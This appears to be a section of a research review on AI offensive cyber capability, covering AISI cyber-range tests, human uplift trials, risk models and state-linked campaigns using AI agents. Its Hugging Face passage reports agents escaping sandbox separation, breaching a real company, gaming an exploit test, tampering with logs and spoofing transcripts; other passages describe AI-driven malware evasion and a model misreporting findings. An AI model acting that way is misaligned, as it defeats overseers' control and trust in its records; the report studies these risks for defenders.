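Ten runs per model can reliably detect only a very large difference. If one model fails all ten, another has to succeed at least five times before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. By this standard, the early Mythos Preview did not clearly beat Opus 4.6's 0 of 10 with its 3 of 10, although its higher average number of completed steps suggests a real improvement. A single success shows that a model can complete the attack. For a defender, that may matter more than whether the true rate is 20% or 50%, because an attacker can often try again.

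### Zero Energy

The Last Ones was an easy target in some ways, because its designers had left a route through the network for the model to find and its defences were weak. AISI concluded in April 2026 that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it was inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. AISI then built harder ranges, and on 1 December it published the results from the hardest so far in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

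Zero Energy simulates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The designers worked out how attackers were likely to approach the network and planned its defences accordingly, as a careful company would, but they did not plan a route through it. In the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI explains that it wanted to find out whether a model could discover one for itself.

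GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and a fault in AISI's infrastructure cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, though AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

The difference between Sol and the two newer models is far too large to be luck. Even twelve successes against three failures would rule out luck. But we can't tell from the results which of the two Astra models is more reliable, since the confidence intervals are 74–100% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 72–100% for GPT-6 Astra. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

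News reports focused on GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some contrasted this with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares the time to build a test with the time to pass it, and doesn't show how long human attackers would need. AISI also can't say exactly how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

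How the models solved it may matter more than how quickly they did. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before. This behavior suggests that closing well-known routes into a network will protect it less than it used to, because these models can look for routes nobody has described.

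One limit AISI reported is that it switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI told *The Guardian* that AISI had tested a pre-launch version, and that the released model had tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. A state that stole the model's parameters would avoid both the safeguards and the vetting.

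A configuration mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They still had no login details, but AISI says they effectively began as an attacker who already had a foothold inside the network. Zero Energy therefore doesn't show that the models can break in from outside. The next version will test attacks from outside and attacks from an existing foothold separately.

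How much this weakens the result depends on the attacker. It matters less for criminals who can already get into a network but cannot spread inside it, because the models did the part these criminals cannot do. Attackers may also be able to reuse footholds. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model saving time and money by building on a different model's progress against the same system. But the mistake may have let the models reach systems that AISI's design was supposed to protect, in which case the network was less secure than the designers thought.

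AISI cut off the models' internet access during the test. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. A smaller network offers fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI has not yet tested other developers' models on Zero Energy, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic or Google. AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that always succeeds hasn't reached its limit.

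AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models Critical, the higher level in its risk policy, because the models devised and carried out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, which fits that model's failure on the range.

The security-testing company Irregular was more cautious about GPT-6 Astra's abilities. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* warns that attackers could use the model to pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but adds that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two findings are compatible if Zero Energy was only partly hardened, which the accidental foothold makes more likely. Neither finding shows how many real companies are better protected than Zero Energy.

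### Networks with defenders

Companies protect their networks partly by making them hard to get through, such as by installing fixes and limiting what each account can do. They also watch for attacks so that someone can stop them. Zero Energy had the first kind of protection, including automated security controls, and the Astra models got through it every time. But it had no security team to notice them and respond, so the test can't show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access once noticed, or seriously damage a working company.

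A model that always succeeds on an unwatched network could usually fail on a watched one, because a long attack gives defenders many chances to detect it. If an attack takes 32 steps, as in The Last Ones, and each step has a 2% chance of alerting a defender who then stops the attack, the attacker gets through undetected about 52% of the time. With a 5% chance at each step, this falls to 19%. These figures are only illustrative, since real steps are not equally risky and defenders miss or ignore many alerts.

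The Last Ones did not penalize models for actions that would have set off alarms, so the test did not encourage stealth. A model told to stay hidden might do better than these tests suggest, or it might need much longer. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on Zero Energy lasted 15 hours even without the need to stay hidden, which would give an alert security team some time to react. It would give much less protection to a company whose security staff work only during the day.

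On Irregular's individual challenges, GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at attacking but hardly any better at avoiding detection. Astra scored 100% in simulated network attack, up from 94% for Sol, and 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. It scored 52% in evasion, compared with 51% for Sol. This is one reason to expect a larger gap between test results and real attacks on well-monitored networks.

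Many organisations don't monitor their networks well, though. A small water company or local council may have no one watching at night, and its defences may be weaker than Zero Energy's. The range's lack of a security team makes it more realistic for such organisations.

RAND argues that tests of attack ability should now include active defenders because models are close to solving both isolated puzzles and simulated networks that have no defenders. AISI reached a similar conclusion after testing Mythos Preview and plans to add monitoring and live responses to attacks.

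### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes that should have kept them apart, but they found a way to communicate through a shared message board and carried out the attack over several days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports findings from six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

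The agents do not seem to have sought Hugging Face's data for its own sake. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, explains that within four hours they had found a way to cheat on the test, ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheating, and also tried to tamper with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 700 agents took part in the attack, apparently to learn how the scoring worked.

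The break-in provides evidence that a range can't, because Hugging Face was a working company whose network wasn't built as a test. But it was a single event with no comparison, so it doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed or whether fewer agents could have done it. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and a group that shares its discoveries on this scale may be much more capable than one agent working alone. OpenAI says that Astra, the model that later solved Zero Energy, was not involved.

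The incident also makes other test results harder to trust. noze reports that 7% of the ag transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. If an agent can falsify the record of what it did, testers need a way to check its success that it can't interfere with. The investigators depended on OpenAI for access, although they say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise.

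## Trials and risk models of how much a human attacker gains

AISI's ranges test a model working alone, but criminals and governments will often have a person using the model. Researchers run trials with volunteers and build risk models to estimate how much that person gains, and whether novices, competent criminals or elite state teams gain most. The risk models combine estimates about attackers to calculate expected damage.

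### How an uplift trial works

In a human uplift trial, researchers recruit volunteers and randomly assign half to use a model. The other half, the control group, gets only ordinary tools such as a search engine. Everyone attempts the same task with the same time limit. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in talent, experience and motivation, so a large difference in results probably comes from the model. If 40% of people succeed with the model and 25% succeed without it, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Researchers can also compare how long people took. They calculate the uplift separately for each skill level to find out who gains most.

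Testing a model without a human user can make it look too weak or too strong. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a model alone on a simulated company network, where it found 22 weaknesses but never got past the internet-facing machines. When 20 people used the same model on the same network, most of them got further. The model ran alone only once, so it may have been unlucky, but that run by itself would have suggested that the internal network was safe.

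People can also make a model less effective. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied 41 participants in a 24-hour university hacking contest and ran AI agents on the same challenges. The best agent would have come second overall and cost about $96. Many participants did worse because they gave their AI assistant vague requests and left out details it needed.

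### What the trials found

The largest trial of attack skills was RAND's for AISI, which ran between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND gave 157 people three simulated attacks to carry out from start to finish (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Half could use models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the easiest attack, the models raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

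The differences in completion rates were generally not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a real gain. If a model raised novices' success from 30% to 48%, a trial would need more than 110 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Showing that novices gain more than technical users takes an even larger sample, because the estimates of both gains are uncertain.

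Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think the models gave people some basic skills and the motivation to continue. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants who finished were 1.4 times faster. These figures weren't significant either, and they cover only people who finished. If AI helped some weaker participants finish, the finishers with AI weren't comparable to those without it.

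The models' safeguards were on, and half of the people with AI access had a request refused. The trial therefore better reflects what an ordinary customer could do in 2025 than AISI's tests with safeguards off do.

The result went out of date quickly. In a follow-up published in June 2026, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers gave it simple instructions that contained no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck. People in the trial had worked with a chatbot for up to eight hours and mostly failed. The follow-up had no human participants, so it doesn't measure uplift, but a novice who can install the agent would probably now gain far more than the trial suggested.

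Yu and colleagues' trial comes closer to testing this, because half of its participants used an agent. They recruited 40 people, matched them in pairs by experience and randomly gave one person in each pair Claude Code running a DeepSeek model. Everyone had eight hours to find weaknesses in the same network. People with the agent averaged 15.3 valid findings, and those without it averaged 5.6. The person with the agent did better in 18 of the 20 pairs.

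All 40 participants got into the outermost part of the network, but only 3 of the 20 without AI got any further, compared with 13 of the 20 with it. If we ignore the pairing, a gap this large would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time. This matters because spreading through a network used to require a skilled operator. Yu and colleagues chose a model that rarely refused such work, which may partly explain why they found a clear effect with far fewer people than RAND used.

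However, the model also made people more likely to attack systems they did not have permission to test. Fifteen of the 20 people with AI did so, compared with two of the 20 without it. This would not bother most criminals, but a government trying to limit an operation would have reason to worry.

A third trial tested a single skill, working out what a program does without seeing its source code. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) gave 24 novices and 24 experts two programs to analyse, and each person had a model's help with one of them. The help raised novices' rate of comprehension by about 98%, to the experts' level, while the experts gained little. The models sometimes misled experts who were looking for vulnerabilities.

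| Study | Participants | Task | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 novices and technical users | Three complete attacks | With and without a chatbot | On the easiest attack, 18 points more success for novices and 5 for technical users; generally not significant |
| Yu and colleagues | 40, in pairs matched by experience | Finding weaknesses in a company network | With and without an agent | 13 of 20 reached internal systems with AI, 3 of 20 without |
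| Basque and colleagues | 24 novices, 24 experts | Understanding two programs | Each person had help with one program | Comprehension up about 98% for novices, little change for experts |
| Tang and colleagues | 41, mostly undergraduates | Hacking contest | No control group | No estimate of uplift |

### Why there are so few

Two other studies tested people working with AI, but neither measured an attacker's uplift. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity* (2026) compared one novice who had an AI agent with 29 people from an earlier contest. With only one novice, the study can't separate the agent's effect from the novice's talent. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri, 2025) tested 58 people on defensive tasks, spotting phishing emails and intrusions. AI help improved their performance, so a full account of uplift would also have to include defenders.

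Researchers have studied human uplift more often for other weapons than for cyberattacks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists at least seven studies with human participants since 2023 on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Their results range from no significant uplift to novices answering questions about four times as accurately.

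Trials are expensive, and it is hard to keep a control group away from AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, notes that search engines now include AI and that volunteers can use commercial models at home after a session. Both problems would make uplift look smaller than it is. RAND found that a trial can also take longer than the gap between two generations of models.

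Trials of elite attackers face a more basic problem, because researchers can't recruit government hacking teams, withhold AI from half of them and observe them spying on real targets. Volunteers differ from such teams in more than skill. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that tests specify six attributes of the attacker being studied: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. An eight-hour trial with paid volunteers can vary the first two, but it can't reproduce a state's budget or its willingness to wait two years.

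### Novices or experts

Irregular's *Frontier AI is empowering the least capable cyber actors* argues that the weakest attackers benefit, while the effect on top-tier hackers is less clear. Basque and colleagues' results support both claims, and the RAND trial provides weak evidence for the same pattern. The likely reason is that experts already know much of what a model can provide.

Others argue that experts gain more because they know what to ask for and can tell when the model is wrong. Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* acknowledges that AI lets unskilled people attack, but says that AI systems "do better in the hands of skilled attackers". Tang and colleagues found that experts wrote more detailed requests and got better results, while many novices repeated a question and hoped for a better answer. Lawfare reported that open-weight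 models were speeding up experts' attacks before the models could run a whole campaign themselves.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because an expert can get better results with a model than a novice does without gaining more from it. If a model raises a novice's chance of success from 5% to 25% and an expert's from 60% to 80%, both gain 20 percentage points, but the novice's chance grows fivefold and the expert's by only a third. Tang and colleagues had no control group, so they can show that experts did better than novices when using AI, but not that experts gained more from it.

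The choice of task can also affect how much AI appears to help. Success rates cannot improve on tasks that experts would have solved anyway, or on tasks that novices still cannot solve with AI. A fair comparison needs tasks that each group sometimes fails. For a top state team, these would be operations that take months.

Yu and colleagues' records show how a person can affect how far a model gets. When one participant's model reported that it had run out of options, the participant told it to keep looking, and it reached the internal network. Another participant accepted a similar report and stopped. But telling a model to keep trying takes persistence more than expertise, and an agent could be set up to do it automatically.

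Other results suggest that expertise still matters. The highest score in the trial, 158, went to somebody without AI, while the best score with AI was 135. Two people without AI reached the internal network by a route that nobody with AI managed to use. Of the 13 people who got in with AI, 12 used the same entry point. Attackers who rely on one model may therefore behave alike. That would help defenders who know that model's usual methods, and experts who can find other routes would keep an advantage.

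The evidence that novices gain a lot is now fairly strong, at least for attacks on unmonitored systems with known flaws. Competent attackers probably gain a lot too, since Yu and colleagues found a large average effect among people who could all get into the network without help. There is almost no direct evidence for elite teams. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) predicts that autonomous agents will reduce the labour states need for cyberattacks, and that criminals and less capable states will gain access as costs fall. If so, elite teams may benefit early by doing more of what they already do well. Skill may also be the wrong focus, since Anthropic found that the highest-risk misusers of its models stood out by how far they let a model direct an attack.

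### From uplift to expected damage

A trial cannot show how much extra harm a model will cause, because that also depends on how many people attack and how often. Quantitative risk models try to combine these factors. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine of them, in a project led by the non-profit SaferAI. Each covers one kind of attacker and target, from amateurs sending phishing emails to top state teams engaged in espionage. In simplified form, the calculation is:

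expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

An attack fails if any necessary step fails, so its chance of success is the chances of the steps multiplied together. Suppose a gang has an 80% chance of getting into a network, a 12.5% chance of then spreading through it and a 50% chance of then completing the attack. Its overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.125 × 0.5, or 5%. An AI model that raised the chance of getting in to 100% would raise the overall chance only to 6.25%, while one that doubled the chance of spreading would raise it to 10%.

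The table shows what happens when a model changes different parts of the calculation. All the numbers are invented.

| Invented case | Gangs | Attempts per gang | Chance of success | Successful attacks | Average damage | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 100 | 20 | 5% | 100 | $200,000 | $20 million |
| Model triples attempts | 100 | 60 | 5% | 300 | $200,000 | $60 million |
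| Model triples attempts, but the extra victims are smaller | 100 | 60 | 5% | 300 | $100,000 | $30 million |
| Model triples the chance of success | 100 | 20 | 15% | 300 | $200,000 | $60 million |

In the second case, total damage triples even though no gang has become better at hacking, so a trial that measured only success on one task would find no uplift. The third case is probably more realistic, because gangs that already choose the most profitable victims would have to use the extra attempts on smaller ones, and total damage would rise by half.

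Murray and colleagues estimated that the best AI available in late 2025 increased expected damage in seven of their nine scenarios, with the largest relative increase for amateur phishing. Otherwise, they found no consistent tendency for AI to help weaker or stronger attackers more. In the models, ransomware gangs with AI made many more successful attacks on small companies but only modestly more on large ones.

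Expected damage fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The fall came partly from an assumption that AI tools might hinder skilled teams somewhat, and partly from how the estimators expressed uncertainty. They often gave narrower ranges than the original figures, which removed some of the very high values and lowered the average. The fall therefore isn't good evidence that AI makes spies less effective.

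### Why the numbers depend on experts

Nobody has data that link a benchmark score to the number of attacks criminals will attempt. Attackers don't publish their failures, victims often hide their losses, and no trial can measure a model that doesn't exist yet. Murray and colleagues therefore asked cybersecurity experts what would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular benchmark tasks. They used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, discuss their reasons and then revise the estimates. Finally, they drew repeatedly from the experts' ranges to produce a spread of possible totals.

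Collecting expert estimates takes a lot of work. The team approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 estimates for a single scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. Both the human and the simulated experts assessed the ransomware scenario, and the humans predicted much larger increases in damage, in some cases more than ten times as large. The estimates for the other eight scenarios may therefore understate the risk.

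The human experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage they cause. These quantities directly affect the total, as the worked example shows. If one expert thinks a model will double the number of attacks and another thinks it will multiply them by ten, their totals differ fivefold even if they agree about everything else. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but readers can at least use the published estimates to see which factor the experts disagree about.

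The models also assume that attackers have full access to an AI's abilities and that defenders do not adapt. Both assumptions raise the estimated damage. But the main estimates are for an AI that could solve 55% of Cybench, which is now weak. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* put the top score at 82% by November 2025, and Mythos Preview later solved every challenge Anthropic gave it. Murray and colleagues' estimates for an AI that could reliably solve all the tasks in their benchmarks were significantly higher, and are probably more relevant now.

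## Case reports of state-sponsored operations

Murray and colleagues had to ask experts how attackers would use AI because they had few real attacks to study. Case reports have begun to fill that gap. Each describes an attack, or several by the same group, that somebody investigated at the time or afterwards. Most case reports involving AI come from two kinds of investigator, each of whom sees only part of the operation.

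An AI developer can read what an attacker asked its model to do and how the model responded. It can watch an agent choose a step, fail and try again. But it usually can't see the victim's network, so it may not know whether a theft happened. It also can't see what an attacker does after switching to another company's model or to an open-weight model run privately.

Incident responders, who work for the victim, can see which machines the attackers reached and what they copied. But a command looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it, so responders have to infer the use of AI from clues such as speed, unless the attackers leave their own files behind.

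Investigators must also infer which government is behind an operation, which they do by comparing its targets, tools, language and working hours with those of earlier operations. Chinese-language comments in a program's code suggest that a Chinese speaker wrote it, but they don't show who paid for it, and a careful attacker could fake them.

### GTG-1002

In September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code. Two months later, its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described the group responsible, which it called GTG-1002. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. GTG-1002 targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, but Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

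Human operators chose the targets and built the system that let Claude work on them. Claude then did most of the work of studying networks, breaking into them, spreading through them and sorting stolen data. The operators made a few important decisions, such as whether to move from studying a target to attacking it, and what to take. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, meaning carrying out the attack rather than planning it.

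Anthropic didn't explain how it measured this share. If it measured hours of labour, people did only 10 to 20% of the work, so the same team could run five to ten times as many operations. If it counted commands, the figure is a much weaker measure of labour, because an agent may issue hundreds of commands that a skilled operator wouldn't need.

Claude also claimed to have found passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. These errors also make it harder for developers to investigate an attack, because a model's claim to have stolen something may be false.

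Outside researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, complained that Anthropic had published too little evidence. Its report left out indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as server addresses, that defenders can look for in their own networks. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group doubted that attackers could get models to comply with their requests so much more often than everyone else could. Anthropic also corrected its announcement, which had first said the attack involved thousands of requests per second, to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

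The complaint about evidence was fair, and no outsider has been able to check the 80 to 90% estimate. Doubts about whether a model could do such work are now less justified, because within five months Mythos Preview had completed a whole simulated corporate attack by itself.

Other writers soon treated the estimate as settled. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, call the campaign part of a "critical turning point". They contrast it with a case from early 2025 in which a criminal with limited skills used a coding agent to extort 17 organisations, with more human involvement. But Anthropic reported both cases, so the contrast depends on what one company saw and chose to publish.

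### GTG-20006

Anthropic published much more detail the following year, this time including indicators of compromise. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One of the groups, GTG-20006, spied on Ukrainian and other European governments. Anthropic describes its attribution as consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) explains that Western intelligence agencies attribute Midnight Blizzard to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

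Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the group had planned to attack, studied or actually attacked. They included ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies, think tanks and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. A target in this sense isn't necessarily a victim, but Anthropic also describes substantial thefts:

- The group copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. It also stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built, which revealed its suppliers and an unannounced product.
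- It went after the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former high-level Ukrainian officials.
- It took mail records from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute.
- It stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa, along with registry data on more than half a million companies.

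The group also compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, which let it reach travellers, including people connected with Ukraine.

AI helped GTG-20006 at every stage, from researching targets to organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The most unusual use was to help the group's malware (harmful software) avoid detection. Security products recognise known malware, so an attacker normally has to rebuild a tool once defenders have identified it, which takes skilled work and slows the attacker down. GTG-20006 had AI agents check whether security products were detecting its tools. If a tool was detected, the agents changed and retested it until it no longer was.

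Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted this burden back onto defenders, "at least in theory". The caution is justified, because defenders can look for unusual behaviour, such as an account that suddenly copies every mailbox, as well as for particular programs. The group automated the rebuilding of its tools, but we don't know how many victims would have stopped it if it had rebuilt them by hand.

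People still directed the intrusions, and Anthropic says they stepped in mainly to refine the instructions for the automated work. Across the cyber operations in its report, people chose the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen. An intelligence service would probably want people to keep making these decisions even if a model could, because targeting the wrong embassy could cause a diplomatic crisis.

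Microsoft had published an investigation of the hotel attacks in July 2026, and Martin reports that it linked them to a subgroup of Midnight Blizzard. This gives some independent support to both the attribution and the account of the attacks. The evidence about how much work Claude did, however, comes from Anthropic's own records.

The group used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable or Mythos models. The operation therefore shows that a state found less capable models useful, but not what a state could do with the best model available.

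### From assistance to agents

State-sponsored actors used AI long before they let it run attacks. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that groups linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea had used OpenAI's models mainly for research, translation and simple coding. As late as October 2025, OpenAI wrote that attackers were adding AI to old methods to work faster and had gained no new attack abilities from its models. A month later, Anthropic reported that GTG-1002 had also relied on familiar methods, but had used a model to carry out most of them. The two companies were also watching different customers, which may explain part of the apparent conflict between their reports.

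Google's Threat Intelligence Group has published the most continuous record of the change. The group draws on evidence of how Gemini is used and on the work of Mandiant, Google's incident response unit, so it can sometimes see both the attacker's requests and the victim's network.

In November 2025 Google reported the first malware that called on a language model while running, which let it produce new code during an attack. APT28, a group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence, had used one such program, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. Google described the development as "still nascent". It also said that North Korean, Iranian and Chinese state-sponsored actors had tried to use AI for tasks ranging from researching targets and writing phishing messages to stealing data. One Iranian group accidentally revealed its server's address to Gemini while asking for help with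 a program, which helped Google disrupt the group's operations.

As of February 2026, Google still described mostly productivity gains, such as faster research and more convincing phishing conversations, and said that attackers were "beginning to show interest" in agents. In May, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported a shift from early experiments to "industrial-scale" use. The security company Trend Micro similarly found that China-aligned groups were using AI to improve exploits and build malware in the first half of 2026, and that Russia- and North Korea-aligned groups were using commercial AI too. In one case in Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026), an agent explored a network and spread through it by itself.

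Google reported in September that Chinese state-linked hackers were running AI models inside networks they had already broken into, both to automate their work and to avoid detection, according to OECD's *Chinese Hackers Use AI to Automate and Conceal Cyberattacks* (2026). Their targets were academic, medical and military organisations in North America. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes another operation, in which agents took over a cloud resource, then planned and carried out a mass theft of login details in under six hours. This is very fast for a multi-stage attack, but ITPro doesn't attribute the operation to a state.

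In November, Google reported what it believes is the first attack that AI ran from beginning to end. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes the system, which Google named exploit_agent. It used several agents to find and exploit vulnerabilities, with no person involved in the intrusion. Judging by the stolen data, the targets were French websites in media, entertainment and education. "Fully automated" describes only the attack, since someone still had to build and start the system.

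Google identified the operators as Russian speakers from comments in their code but didn't name a group or a state, so they could be criminals or spies. Google also found that the system gave up stealth for speed and left a lot of evidence. This probably suits a criminal who wants many easy victims better than an intelligence service that wants to stay hidden for years.

The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a wider move from simple prompting to systems of several agents. Google had seen attackers use freely available agent frameworks, which are ready-made scaffolds for attack, against an aerospace organisation in the United States and organisations across Asia. DiMolfetta's (2026) headline, *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*, calls the American case an intrusion. Otto more cautiously describes activity "targeting" the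 organisation, and names no sponsor and reports no theft. The choice of target is not enough to attribute the attack to a foreign government, even though an aerospace company is an obvious target for one.

Google did attribute other activity to states. A group linked to China was building an automated attack framework, probably for espionage. DiMolfetta reports that Chinese and North Korean hackers were using AI to analyse stolen information, impersonate recruiters and spread through networks. North Korean hackers were therefore still using AI for ordinary deception, which it can make easier without any advance in hacking. Agents are being used alongside these earlier applications of AI.

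Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The rise is consistent with AI helping attackers find flaws, but the count doesn't show who used AI. AI also produces a lot of rubbish. After the makers of PHP, a programming language for websites, fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Google thought AI had probably written them, and most didn't work.

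### Vapor Panda

*VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), by the American security company CrowdStrike, describes the clearest example of a state-sponsored group using agents at scale. It reports that a Chinese group used the agent framework ARTEX with the Chinese model DeepSeek and a second commercial model to attack more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) lists foreign ministries, a European country's presidency and 19 American organisations in fields such as defence and semiconductors among the targets.

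CrowdStrike's investigators recovered transcripts of the group's sessions with its agents, which incident responders rarely see. Zorz (2026), in *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*, reports that a human operator chose the targets and set the goals. The agents chose most of the steps, using familiar methods, and the operator stepped in at important points with instructions in Chinese.

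In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator also gave the agent access keys from data stolen in 2022. The agent used them to read officials' mail and, with other leaked material, reached the internal network. This suggests that established spies may gain more from agents than novices do, partly because they have years of stolen data that an agent can use.

The campaign's success rate depends on what counts as success. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers were active inside nine organisations, or about 4% of the targets. *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026), citing CrowdStrike, gives a wider count of about 70% of targets, or roughly 140 organisations, where the company had either confirmed a compromise or had moderate confidence in one. Both figures could be right, since a group may get into a system and do nothing more there, but the evidence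 for the larger figure is much weaker than the evidence for the nine confirmed cases.

ARTEX's speed is easier to establish. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Kapko that human attackers typically issue up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. That is more than 37 times as many, though progress doesn't necessarily increase in proportion. In one intrusion, the planning agents alone processed about 1.4 billion input tokens. At the price AISI paid for Claude Opus 4.6, this would cost roughly $1,200, which a government can easily afford for access to a foreign ministry.

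Microsoft attributed separate attacks with ARTEX to another Chinese group, Storm-0940, including one that reached customers of the software company ConnectWise. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found Chinese-speaking attackers using a different framework against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. Zorz reports that these attackers broke in by hand. After they installed the agent, it took three to four days to gain control of administrator accounts, according to the same report. Kaspersky didn't link them to a known group. Because three companies with different customers saw Chinese or Chinese-speaking attackers use agents in similar ways, CrowdStrike is unlikely to have misread one unusual case.

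American officials suspect that China-aligned hackers used AI in recent breaches of systems linked to the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture. International Business Times' *China Is Likely Behind Recent Cyber Attacks On CIA, FBI, USDA* (2026), which relies on a *New York Times* report of 4 December, says the attackers may have used ARTEX. The officials are anonymous, the scope of the breaches is unknown, and the attacks may have been only opportunistic probing, so the case adds little so far to what CrowdStrike found.

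| Case | Reported by | Suspected sponsor | What people did | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Anthropic | China | Chose targets and approved important steps | A handful of confirmed intrusions among about 30 targets |
| GTG-20006 | Anthropic | Russia | Directed intrusions and refined the AI's instructions | Mail from at least eight organisations; over 300,000 identity records |
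| Vapor Panda | CrowdStrike | China | Chose targets, supplied stolen keys and intervened at important points | Activity inside nine organisations; about 140 confirmed or suspected compromises |
| exploit_agent | Google | None named | Built the system, but took no part in the intrusion | Stolen data pointing to French websites |

### How common, and how different without AI

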